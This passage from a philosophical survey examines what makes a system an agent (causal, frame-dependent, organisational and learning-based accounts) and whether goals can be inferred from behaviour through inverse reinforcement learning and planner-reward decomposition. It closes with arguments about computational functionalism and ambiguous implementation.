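Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on below 20 degrees, and someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19 degrees, the thermostat still switches the heater on, and the room gets colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the modification, they would probably have built it to switch on above 20 degrees. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent.

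They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. If the buttons in a video game had different effects, training would produce a different policy, but a policy already trained on the old effects and frozen would generally keep pressing the buttons as before. The training process is therefore an agent, while the trained policy usually is not. They think this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

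Frozen networks like those Wang and colleagues trained on two-armed bandits are harder to classify. They would switch arms if the other arm became better, but, as before, that counts as a new policy only relative to some bases. So to apply the causal definition, we have to decide what counts as the policy.

The definition also requires that the system be suitably informed of the change. A person who has not heard that the heater now cools will make the same mistake as the thermostat, but she is still an agent because telling her would change what she does. However, one could also "inform" a thermostat by reversing its wiring, or a frozen network by retraining it. Most people would call the rewiring a repair, but retraining is less clear, since it might inform the old system or build a new one. Anyone applying the definition must decide how much one can alter a system before it becomes a different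 system.

### Does every condition for agency need a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices of this kind are unavoidable. On their account, a system with agency has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice. These four choices make up a *reference frame*, and they conclude that whether a system has agency depends on the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

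Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Jiang's result about colour-blind cameras similarly showed that whether a learner is optimal can depend on the boundary. But some of this dependence does not make agency a matter of perspective, because moving the boundary changes which system is being described. A traveller weighs more with a suitcase than without one, but weight is not a matter of perspective, since "the traveller" and "the traveller with the suitcase" are different objects. Likewise, if the thermostat is not an agent but the combination of the thermostat and its designers is, the two verdicts are about different systems and do not conflict. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one might see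 the boundary as a special case, and say that their argument does not rest on it alone.

The source of an action depends on which variables a causal model includes. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues accept that their algorithm's results depend on the variables. If researchers leave a goal out of the model, for instance, the algorithm may label one of that goal's causes as the goal. This looks more like a mistake caused by missing information than evidence that agency is relative to the model.

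A better example for the argument is *actor-critic* learning, in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction. A detailed model of this system has two agents. The actor aims to follow the critic's advice, and the critic aims to predict rewards accurately. A coarser model has one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. So the number of agents can depend on the level of detail, even when there is no mistake or omission to correct.

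Anything can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such cases requires a standard for when a goal is meaningful. This need does not make the choice of standard arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues say it is. The causal test, for example, excludes the rock because the rock does nothing differently when its effects change. But reasonable standards sometimes conflict. AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent if the test is how simply a goal explains its moves, but a frozen version of it probably fails the causal test.

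Adaptation raises the same problem. One observer may count any change of output in response to an input as adapting, while another may say that a policy which always gives the same output for the same input never adapts. The theorem about bases supports the claim that both descriptions are available for every system, although, as with learning, the mechanism is sometimes a reason to prefer one.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs another assumption, because four conditions that each depend on the frame could have a combination that fails in every frame. For example, whether a shop is to the left or right of a bank depends on which side of the street one stands on, but "the shop is both left and right of the bank" is false from everywhere. Similarly, if a rock's goal is to look like a rock, it always achieves that goal, so it has nothing to adapt in pursuit of it. To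 show that agency depends on the frame, one has to find a system that meets all four conditions in one reasonable frame and fails at least one of them in another. The thermostat is a good candidate, but the argument does not establish that a rock or a human being is one.

### Relative or arbitrary?

Velocity also depends on a reference frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Both velocities are correct, not matters of opinion. A simple rule converts one into the other, and observers in both frames agree about how much faster one passenger is moving than another.

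Agency resembles velocity in some ways. It depends on a frame, but that does not let people call anything they like an agent. Once researchers have specified the boundary, the variables and the relevant changes, an experiment can show whether a thermostat adapts, regardless of the answer they want. People who use different frames can also agree on every output the thermostat would produce and on what would happen if someone modified the heater.

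But nobody has found a general rule for converting judgments about agency from one frame to another. The four choices also differ in kind: choosing a boundary or a set of variables is something like choosing a point of view, while choosing what counts as a meaningful goal is closer to deciding what "agent" means. Choosing a frame for velocity doesn't involve deciding what counts as motion. Fever may be a better comparison for the choices about goals and adaptation. Whether a patient has a fever depends on the threshold doctors choose, but the patient's temperature doesn't. If agency is like fever, some of the disagreement is about when to apply the word "agent", and researchers could avoid it by reporting what the system does under each test.

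Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide a rule, which is to prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations. This works well for the chess player in the Game of Life, because any observer who wants to predict its moves without calculating trillions of cells has a reason to treat it as an agent. It works less well for the thermostat, because both descriptions are easy to use.

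The purpose of an investigation matters too. Someone who wants to beat the Go network needs to know what it is trying to achieve, while someone repairing it needs to know which weights are wrong. Kenton and colleagues want to detect goal-directed behaviour, so they often include the process that created a system. Whatever the purpose, they advise researchers to choose variables that they know how to measure and change, and to make sure that no value of one variable logically excludes a value of another. This advice rules out badly chosen frames but permits both models of the actor and critic.

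### Agency from a system's own organisation

Proponents of organisational accounts try to find the boundary and the goals in the system itself. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential account of this kind in 2009. It requires that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), that it be itself a source of its exchanges with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and that its activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own (*normativity*). Abel and colleagues based most of their four conditions on this account.

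A bacterium illustrates all three. It builds and repairs its own membrane, so an observer does not have to decide where to draw the boundary. It drives its own swimming. Swimming towards sugar gives it the energy it needs to keep itself going, and it would die if it consistently swam the wrong way. A thermostat differs because people made its casing and chose its temperature setting. If it lets the room freeze, it fails by their standard, but its existence does not depend on succeeding.

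This is a principled reason to prefer one frame over another, at least for living things, but it is less convincing as a complete account of agency. A candle flame also helps to sustain itself, by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people would call it an agent. Someone on a hunger strike acts for a goal that threatens her survival. Defenders can require more than self-maintenance, or say that the account covers only the simplest kind of agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some definitions equate agency with self-maintenance while others include thermostats, and allows that different fields may need different concepts. Its own definition requires an agent to use a model of the world to deliberate.

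*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects more directly to the intentional stance, on the grounds that interpretations of agency can vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It argues that a theory in which the agent itself determines its actions is more promising, because such a theory tries to explain how an action begins. The criticism is fair, since a stance can predict an action without explaining its origin. But to say that the system as a whole determines its actions, one still has to say what the whole is and which causes count as its own.

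### Agency from learning

Other philosophers think agency depends on a system's past. In Fred Dretske's theory, a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird does it as a result of learning. Some internal state of the bird must correlate with the presence of red pellets, the bird must learn to peck when it is in that state, and the correlation must help to explain why it learned this. The state then represents red pellets, and the pecking is behaviour governed by a thought.

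Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's theory is too broad. AlexNet, a network trained to classify images, meets its conditions. During training, AlexNet labelled each image and then received the correct label. It developed internal states that correlate with pandas and lead it to output "panda". But it does not seem to pursue any goal.

For Butlin, what matters is whether the learning was sensitive to the usefulness of outputs as means to later results. AlexNet's label for one image has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the next situation, and its reward may arrive much later. Q-learning allows for this by adjusting its estimate Q(s, a) of the value of action a in situation s according to the error

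R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and a′ is the best action in the next situation s′.

Suppose pressing a lever opens a door, and eating the food behind it brings a reward of 1. All estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. The first time the system eats, the error for eating is 1. If the system then raises its estimate for eating to 1, the error the next time it presses the lever is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimated value of pressing therefore rises, and the system learns to press the lever because this gives it access to the food, even though pressing never brings an immediate reward.

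Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen policies. He thinks a policy trained by reinforcement learning is still an agent after training ends, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. He denies that a network trained only to copy this policy is an agent, even if it behaves identically. He also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word, because their outputs do not affect their later inputs during that training. Further training could remove this obstacle if it let outputs affect later inputs and evaluated whole sequences of outputs.

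| System | Which description is simpler? | Would it adapt to changed effects? | Does it have the right learning history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only together with its designers | Not an agent |
| Frozen policy from reinforcement learning | Agent, if its goal is simpler to state than its rule | Usually only together with its training | Agent |
| Network trained to copy that policy | Same verdict as for the policy it copies | Not once frozen | Not an agent |
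| Bandit learner that is still learning | Depends on the goals and devices considered | Agent | Usually not an agent |

The two right-hand columns differ in the last row because pulling an arm does not change the situation the learner faces next. Butlin therefore thinks that bandit problems do not generally require the kind of learning that produces agents. The learner would still change its choices if the arms' rewards changed, and the causal definition requires only that.

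Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives another reason why the past matters. He argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it acquires this control by learning. In one of his examples, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and a simple learning program has to block it. At first, the arrows mean nothing to the program, but successful blocks strengthen some of its internal connections. Control then passes from its designers to the program, because its own experience now explains its moves. Räz adds that depending on the past is not enough for control. The push-button lamp's behaviour also depends on its past, but its designer determined in advance how it would respond to every press.

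Dennett asked why the relevant history has to be one of learning, when evolution or design can also connect an internal state to useful behaviour. Butlin answers partly that thermostats and some plants would otherwise count as agents, which he finds unappealing, though he admits that the learning requirement needs more defence. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance would not be an agent at first, a consequence similar to one that historical views of function face.

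Reinforcement learning and imitation could in principle produce two networks with identical weights. On Butlin's account, only the network trained by reinforcement learning would be an agent. This difference would not depend on how anyone describes the networks, but nobody could discover it by inspecting them or watching what they do.

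## Does behaviour fix what a system wants?

People who agree that a system is an agent may still disagree about its goals. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and overestimate her chances, or she may enjoy waiting for the draw. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning is used to find a good policy for given rewards. The inverse problem is to work back from a policy to the *reward function*, which specifies how much each situation or action is worth to the agent.

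### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. For every available action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward in each situation, and γ discounts later rewards. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each situation to any other, under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each situation onwards if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead to at least as much expected future reward as any other action.

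If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. An agent that doesn't care what happens has no reason to change what it does. So no behaviour can rule out the zero reward function. Amin and Singh point out that more experiments don't help, because zero reward is consistent with any result.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This usually rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since its margin is also zero. They also subtracted a penalty for large rewards, which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours reward functions that are zero in all but a few situations. Both preferences are sensible, but they come from the researcher, not the behaviour.

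Another ambiguity is harmless because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, only changes the scale. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations give an agent the same reasons to act as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

### Two buttons

These results assume that the agent acts optimally. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It splits a policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π, which many pairs of planner and reward function can produce.

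Suppose an agent can press one button for coffee or another for tea, and it presses the coffee button. Let R give coffee a reward of 1 and tea a reward of 0.

| Planner and reward | Coffee | Tea | How the planner chooses | Button pressed | Did the agent get what it wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with R | 1 | 0 | highest reward | coffee | yes |
| Anti-rational, with −R | −1 | 0 | lowest reward | coffee | no, it wanted tea |
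| Indifferent, with no reward | 0 | 0 | always coffee | coffee | it wanted nothing |

Watching the agent for longer doesn't settle what it wants. If someone swaps the buttons and the agent still gets coffee, all three pairs still fit its behaviour. In the first, the agent likes coffee and knows how to get it. In the second, it likes tea and always manages to avoid it. In the third, it doesn't care about either drink and follows the rule "press whichever button gives coffee".

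All three pairs also make the same predictions, so we can't choose between them by how well they predict, as Dennett's intentional stance might suggest. The forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* therefore distinguishes attributing preferences in order to satisfy them from attributing them in order to predict behaviour. The difference matters to anyone building a machine to serve people's preferences, because a machine that used the anti-rational pair would bring the coffee drinker tea.

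### Does the simplest pair win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a general preference for simplicity does not justify rejecting the second and third pairs as contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that generates it.

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits the behaviour therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short addition.
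2. Another short addition turns the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. Alternatively, one can define a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and combine it with a *greedy* planner, which always takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing both parts of this greedy pair gives a third possibility.
3. Each of these three *degenerate* pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. For every pair (p, R) that fits, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where c is the length of the additions.

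In the button example, the greedy pair is the same as the rational one, but the two differ when an agent makes mistakes. If a beginner at chess carelessly loses her queen, we would normally say that she wanted to win and missed the threat. Under the greedy pair, she wanted to make that move, as she wanted to make every other move in the game, so neither she nor anyone else ever makes a mistake.

Reversal works for every pair, including the one we would consider correct. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), and

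|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

The proof assumes a programming language in which operations such as "reverse the sign" and "take the highest" have short programs. One could design a language that gives the intended pair a one-symbol name and makes the descriptions of all the others enormously long, but that would assume the answer. The proof also assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy and its environment, though no real observer knows that much. It also counts any function from reward functions to policies as a planner.

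Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair for a human being is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason is that the intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's preferences from their behaviour, without success.

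These reasons show that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The pair's complexity matters only if it makes the pair much longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a chess computer's moves may well score positions and search for good ones. If so, that program already contains the intended planner and reward, and the degenerate pairs are slightly longer because they add a step to it. Whether the same is true of people depends on how brains produce behaviour, and a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

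Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the intended pair should take longer to write down because it contains much more information. It implies how far each of a person's actions falls short of the best one, while the degenerate pairs give the same trivial answer for every action. But the extra information adds no length if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains it, so the reply does not settle the matter.

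Their result about reversal is stronger because it does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the intended pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be only a few symbols longer. The choice of programming language could therefore determine which pair is shorter, as with the two readings of the three-level gate P.

Using other measures of simplicity doesn't change much. If we also count running time, the indifferent pair is still among the simplest, because its planner only has to run the policy. The other two degenerate pairs also remain among the simplest if planners can inspect the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

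### Assuming some rationality

People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* (about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational), and that these do not come from observation alone. They recommend looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest.

One common assumption is *noisy rationality*, which means that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^v, where v is the action's value. Under this assumption, a shopper who chooses brand A over brand B on 90 per cent of visits values A more than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 units. The assumption excludes the reversed pair, since a noisily rational shopper who preferred B would usually buy B. It also excludes zero reward, under which she would buy each brand half the time.

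But suppose she buys A because it is at eye level. The method then wrongly infers a preference from a habit of attention, and more visits only increase the probability it assigns to that preference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as a general difficulty, because any method has to assume some model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and the true relationship in humans is very complex.

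One could argue that we have to assume some rationality, because part of wanting coffee is tending to do what one expects will get coffee. On a functionalist view, a state that reliably leads an agent away from tea is not a desire for tea. Saying that the agent wants tea, as the anti-rational pair implies, would then misuse the word "want".

This is a good reason to reject a complete reversal, but it doesn't help separate desire from error in ordinary cases. A smoker who says she wants to quit may want to quit but lack willpower, or she may want to smoke and say otherwise to please her family. She is mostly rational on both readings, so the meaning of "want" does not determine which of her actions are mistakes.

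### Changing the environment

If we assume that an agent is rational, experiments can reveal a great deal about its goals. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely rearrange an optimal agent's environment can identify its rewards as precisely as desired, apart from the choice of units. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between situations to find the best and the worst, and assigns these values of 1 and 0. The agent then chooses between each other situation and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst. If it prefers a situation to a 50 per cent chance of the best one, but would rather have a 75 per cent chance of the best one than that situation, the situation is worth between 0.5 and 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible values.

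The experimenter can test many situations at once, so even a large environment requires few experiments. Using several environments can give much better estimates than using one. In simulations with 100 squares and a highest reward of 10, the best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly prove that, for agents with a particular kind of noisy rationality, the rewards can be identified from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

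But these proofs depend on the assumption about the planner. An anti-rational agent with rewards −R would make the same choices in every experiment as a rational agent with rewards R, so the experimenter would conclude that its rewards were R. We can learn from experiments whether the agent pursues coffee or the coffee button, for instance, but not whether getting coffee is a success or a failure for it.

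Experiments also have to separate goals from beliefs. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets the probability α that the variable is 1 and watches where the agent switches. Suppose the first treatment can work only if the variable is 1, the second can work only if it is 0, and the agent switches at α = 0.25. If the agent cares only about curing the patient, then 0.25a = 0.75b, where a and b are its estimates of how often the first and second treatments cure patients when they can work. Therefore, a must be three times b.

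This inference requires knowing the agent's goal. An agent that thinks the treatments equally effective, but values a cure by the first treatment three times as much, would switch at the same point. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the same problem for language models. Researchers are often unsure of both a model's beliefs and its goals, and there may be no fact about exactly which of several similar beliefs it has. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) more modestly works out the set of actions an AI system might take given our uncertainty about its model of the world.

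Concern for others adds another unknown. According to *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent's own rewards remain ambiguous even if we know how altruistic it is, unless we observe it in several groups.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that the better hand takes the money. She may want to win and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he will.

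If we could read Alice's algorithm, we might be able to tell what she wants. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. Another estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50 per cent. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, so we first need to know what her states represent.

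Inspecting the mechanism can exclude some pairs. Suppose the agent with two buttons stores one value for coffee and another for tea, and swapping them makes it choose tea instead of coffee. Its choices then depend on those values, so a planner that ignores rewards is the wrong description of its mechanism.

The reversed pair passes this test. If we read the stored values as −R, swapping them swaps the negative rewards, and a planner that picks the lowest reward also changes to tea. Engineers often write the same program either as maximising a reward or as minimising a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The mechanism contains numbers and a rule for choosing between them, but the rule "choose the lowest number" does not determine whether low numbers are good or bad for the agent. Similarly, the two-level gate's voltages do not determine which of them means true. We can call whatever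 the agent reliably pursues "good", but then we again rely on a link between wanting and rational action.

Internal evidence is more useful for telling mistakes from preferences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports probing language models for representations relevant to their goals, without assuming a particular form of reward. Researchers can then judge an agent's actions by what it believes as well as by what is true. For example, an agent may take a long route because its internal map is wrong rather than because it prefers long routes. Flexible probes can mislead, so researchers should also check that changing the represented map changes the route.

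### Inferring goals with Bayes' theorem

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, proposes a way to assign goals to physical objects without first deciding which of them are agents. Preference utilitarianism says we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Applying it to a purely physical world requires a rule for extracting preferences from matter. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, which are simple worlds made of cells, like the Game of Life.

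A *structure* is a pattern of values on a finite set of cells. A utility function u here scores whole histories of the world. If str@i means that the structure str exists at time step i, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the prior probability of the utility function u. Oesterheld suggests using Ray Solomonoff's prior, which favours functions with short descriptions. P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose the structure str at time i. P(str@i) is the sum of P(str@i | u) P(u) over all utility functions.

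Oesterheld accepts that a physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intention" behind it. He therefore treats "the goal of this structure is u" as equivalent to "something that chose this structure had the goal u", although nobody need actually have chosen it.

To illustrate the formula, suppose ten cells can each be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose an approximately rational agent with the goal u would choose the observed pattern with probability 1/4, and one with the goal −u would choose it with probability 1/4,096. An indifferent agent would choose each pattern with probability 1/1,024. Suppose also that describing u takes 5 more bits than describing indifference, that describing −u takes 6 more, and that each extra bit halves the prior.

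| Goal | Relative prior | Chance of choosing this pattern | Posterior, if these are the only candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1/32 | 1/4 | 88.9% |
| −u | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 0.04% |
| indifferent | 1 | 1/1,024 | 11.1% |

Indifference has the highest prior, but it scores poorly because it allows every pattern and so gives little reason to expect this one. The formula therefore deals with the zero-reward problem without ruling out zero reward from the start. It also avoids attributing goals that almost any structure would serve. Entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase whatever structures are present, so its increase around a particular structure is little evidence that the structure's goal is to increase it.

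The reversed goal, −u, has a low posterior for a different reason. We assumed that the chooser is approximately rational, and this assumption separates −u from u. The simplicity prior hardly distinguishes them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect, since the prior of −u is half that of u. If we assumed an anti-rational chooser and exchanged the two probabilities in the third column, −u would have a posterior of about 80 per cent and u about 0.2 per cent. Oesterheld in effect fixes the planner in advance, which is a normative assumption.

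Oesterheld's formula also depends on what a rational agent would choose, and he notes that philosophers disagree about this in some cases. It depends too on prior distributions, which he calls "ultimately subjective" and which vary with the programming language. The formula is incomputable even for a simple cellular automaton. The scale of a utility function is also arbitrary, since doubling u doesn't change a single agent's choices, but it doubles that agent's weight when we add up utilities across agents.

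The proposal does avoid having to choose a single goal. Oesterheld defines a structure's welfare in a history h as the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

U = Σ P(u | str@i) u(h).

When several goals fit a structure about equally well, each contributes to its welfare. But how much each contributes depends on the prior and on the assumed chooser, so two people who agree about every cell can calculate different welfare for the same structure.

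## Does ambiguous implementation show that experience is not computation?

Two people who assign different goals to the same structure may only be using different assumptions, and neither need be wrong. It is harder to accept this about experience. A toothache hurts however anyone describes the brain of the person who has it. Some critics of computational functionalism therefore argue that experience cannot depend on anything as ambiguous as computation. Their argument turns on three claims that cannot all be true:

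1. The computation a system runs fixes its whole experience at that time, and some computations fix different experiences from others.
2. Some system runs two computations that fix different experiences over the same period.
3. A system has at most one whole experience at a time, and there is a definite fact about what it is.

Suppose a device ran one computation that determines an experience of tasting chocolate and another that determines an experience of smelling smoke. By the first claim, it would have both experiences, each complete in itself, but the third claim rules this out.

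If functionalism is supposed to hold for every possible system, one possible device of this kind is enough to refute it, even though nobody has built one. But nobody knows which computations would suffice for an experience, so the second claim is still a conjecture.

### Rejecting the first claim

Searle argued in 1992 that being a symbol is not a physical property. A voltage becomes a symbol only when someone treats it as one, so a brain's experiences cannot come from symbols that someone could read into it.

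Hemmo and Shenker base their argument on a claim about physics that they call the *multiple-computations theorem*. In classical statistical mechanics, a system is always in one exact microscopic state, or microstate, and physical law determines which state comes next. A computational description divides these states into groups and tracks only which group the system is in. Suppose a system moves through six microstates in a cycle. If we group the odd-numbered states together and the even-numbered ones together, the system is an automaton that alternates between two states. If we group 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, the system is an automaton that cycles through three. Both descriptions are true wherever in the cycle the system starts, so neither relies on a single run. Hemmo and Shenker add that interaction with the surroundings cannot single out one grouping, because we would have to group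 the states of the surroundings too. They therefore identify the mind with physical properties of the brain rather than with a computation.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that computation requires a *mapmaker*, a conscious agent who decides which physical states count as which symbols. A device can settle into stable states through a physical process he calls *discretization*, as a transistor does when it holds at 5 volts. But assigning those states to a finite set of symbols, which he calls *alphabetization*, happens in the mapmaker's mind. He argues that the mapmaker must already have experiences to form the concepts that the symbols stand for. Lerchner concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. He uses the term *abstraction fallacy* for the mistake of treating the computational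 description as an intrinsic physical process, and so expecting computation to produce the consciousness it presupposes.

Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a series of stable voltages. With one key the series represents a melody, with another the same melody backwards, and with a third a stream of share prices. It may also be noise if one distinguishes the voltages more or less finely. But if each voltage always stands for the same note or price, these readings are not all possible for every melody. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which he mentions, opens with three equal notes and a lower one. Every such key makes the first three notes equal, so none can give the reversed phrase, which starts with the lower note. The series can represent share prices only if the first three prices are equal. The physical pattern therefore rules out many readings but leaves many others.

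The claim that consciousness must come before computation depends on what "computation" means. If it means manipulating symbols that stand for something, something has to give them meaning. But the states of an automaton are only positions in a pattern of transitions. A functionalist can hold that a physical system with the right pattern has an experience whether or not anyone assigns it symbols.

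Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. The same is true of a neuron, which fires when its membrane voltage crosses a threshold. He can reply that pain is itself a physical process in the brain, but a functionalist can similarly reply that pain is an organised pattern of physical processes.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner's conclusion and trace it to earlier writers, including Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. In one of their examples, a chess program controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They think there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. They concede that larger logical systems have fewer consistent readings, but insist that the function a system computes is always relative to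 a choice about its voltages.

### Relabelling and regrouping

Most of these examples change only the labels, not the system's causal structure. If that structure determines experience, the AND and OR readings of the two-level gate count as the same computation, and relabelling the gates in a brain would not change what the person feels. The second claim requires two different structures, so relabelling cannot support it.

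The same reasoning applies to the agent that we can describe as either maximising a reward or minimising a cost. Both descriptions attribute the same structure to it, so on this view they cannot imply different experiences. Someone who doubts that structure could ever determine whether a state feels good or bad has a reason to reject functionalism, but that reason does not depend on a system running several computations.

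Relabelling does threaten functionalists who think experience depends on what a system's states represent. On their view, adding and multiplying could be different mental processes even when the same machine does both. Like defenders of the semantic account, they need a theory of representation that does not presuppose minds.

Regrouping is a problem even if only structure matters, because it can change the structure. The chain of S and P gates has a different structure under each of its two groupings, and so does Hemmo and Shenker's example. A melody and noise also differ in structure, if distinguishing the voltages more finely turns one into the other. But a cycle of six states is far too simple to be a plausible mind. To establish the second claim, a critic needs a system whose parts support two groupings throughout, each complex enough for an experience.

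### Structures that need no interpreter

Chalmers's conditions exclude accidental readings of rocks, but they allow both groupings of Shagrir's circuits. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, propose that if experience is computational, it must depend on structures a system has regardless of how anyone labels it. They give two criteria that any such structure must meet:

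- *System-intrinsic instantiation* (C1): whether a system has the relevant property stays the same under every relabelling of its variables that preserves its transitions and its responses to interventions.
- *Causal-dynamical organisation under intervention* (C2): the property rests on an organised set of states whose variables constrain one another, and the system's responses to changes in those variables exhibit this organisation.

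A lookup table that copies a network's answers fails C2 because it lacks the network's organisation. A recording fails because altering an intermediate state does not have the effects it would have had in the original. A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets C1 and responds reliably to changes in temperature, but it has only one relevant variable, so nothing in it constrains anything else. A small network that settles into stored patterns, and corrects minor disturbances to them, meets both criteria. Ma and Kanai do not think such a network is conscious. They offer the criteria as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

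The criteria handle labels well. For the two-level gate, the statement "This gate computes AND" fails C1 because swapping the labels 0 and 1 makes it false. "One pair of inputs gives a different output from the other three" stays true after the swap, so it passes.

The three-level gate P is a harder case. Its two groupings are not relabellings of one another in a circuit that also contains S, so C1 gives no reason to reject either grouping. A single P gate fails C2, but only because its output does not affect its inputs. We can add feedback by storing two voltages, x and y, and sending both voltages to P and to S at every step. The output of P becomes the new x, and the output of S becomes the new y.

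| Present x, y | Next x, y if the middle counts as low | Next x, y if the middle counts as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first grouping has two stable states and the second has three, so no relabelling turns one into the other. Each grouping correctly predicts what happens from all nine combinations of physical levels, and in both, x and y affect each other. Both structures therefore meet C1 and C2.

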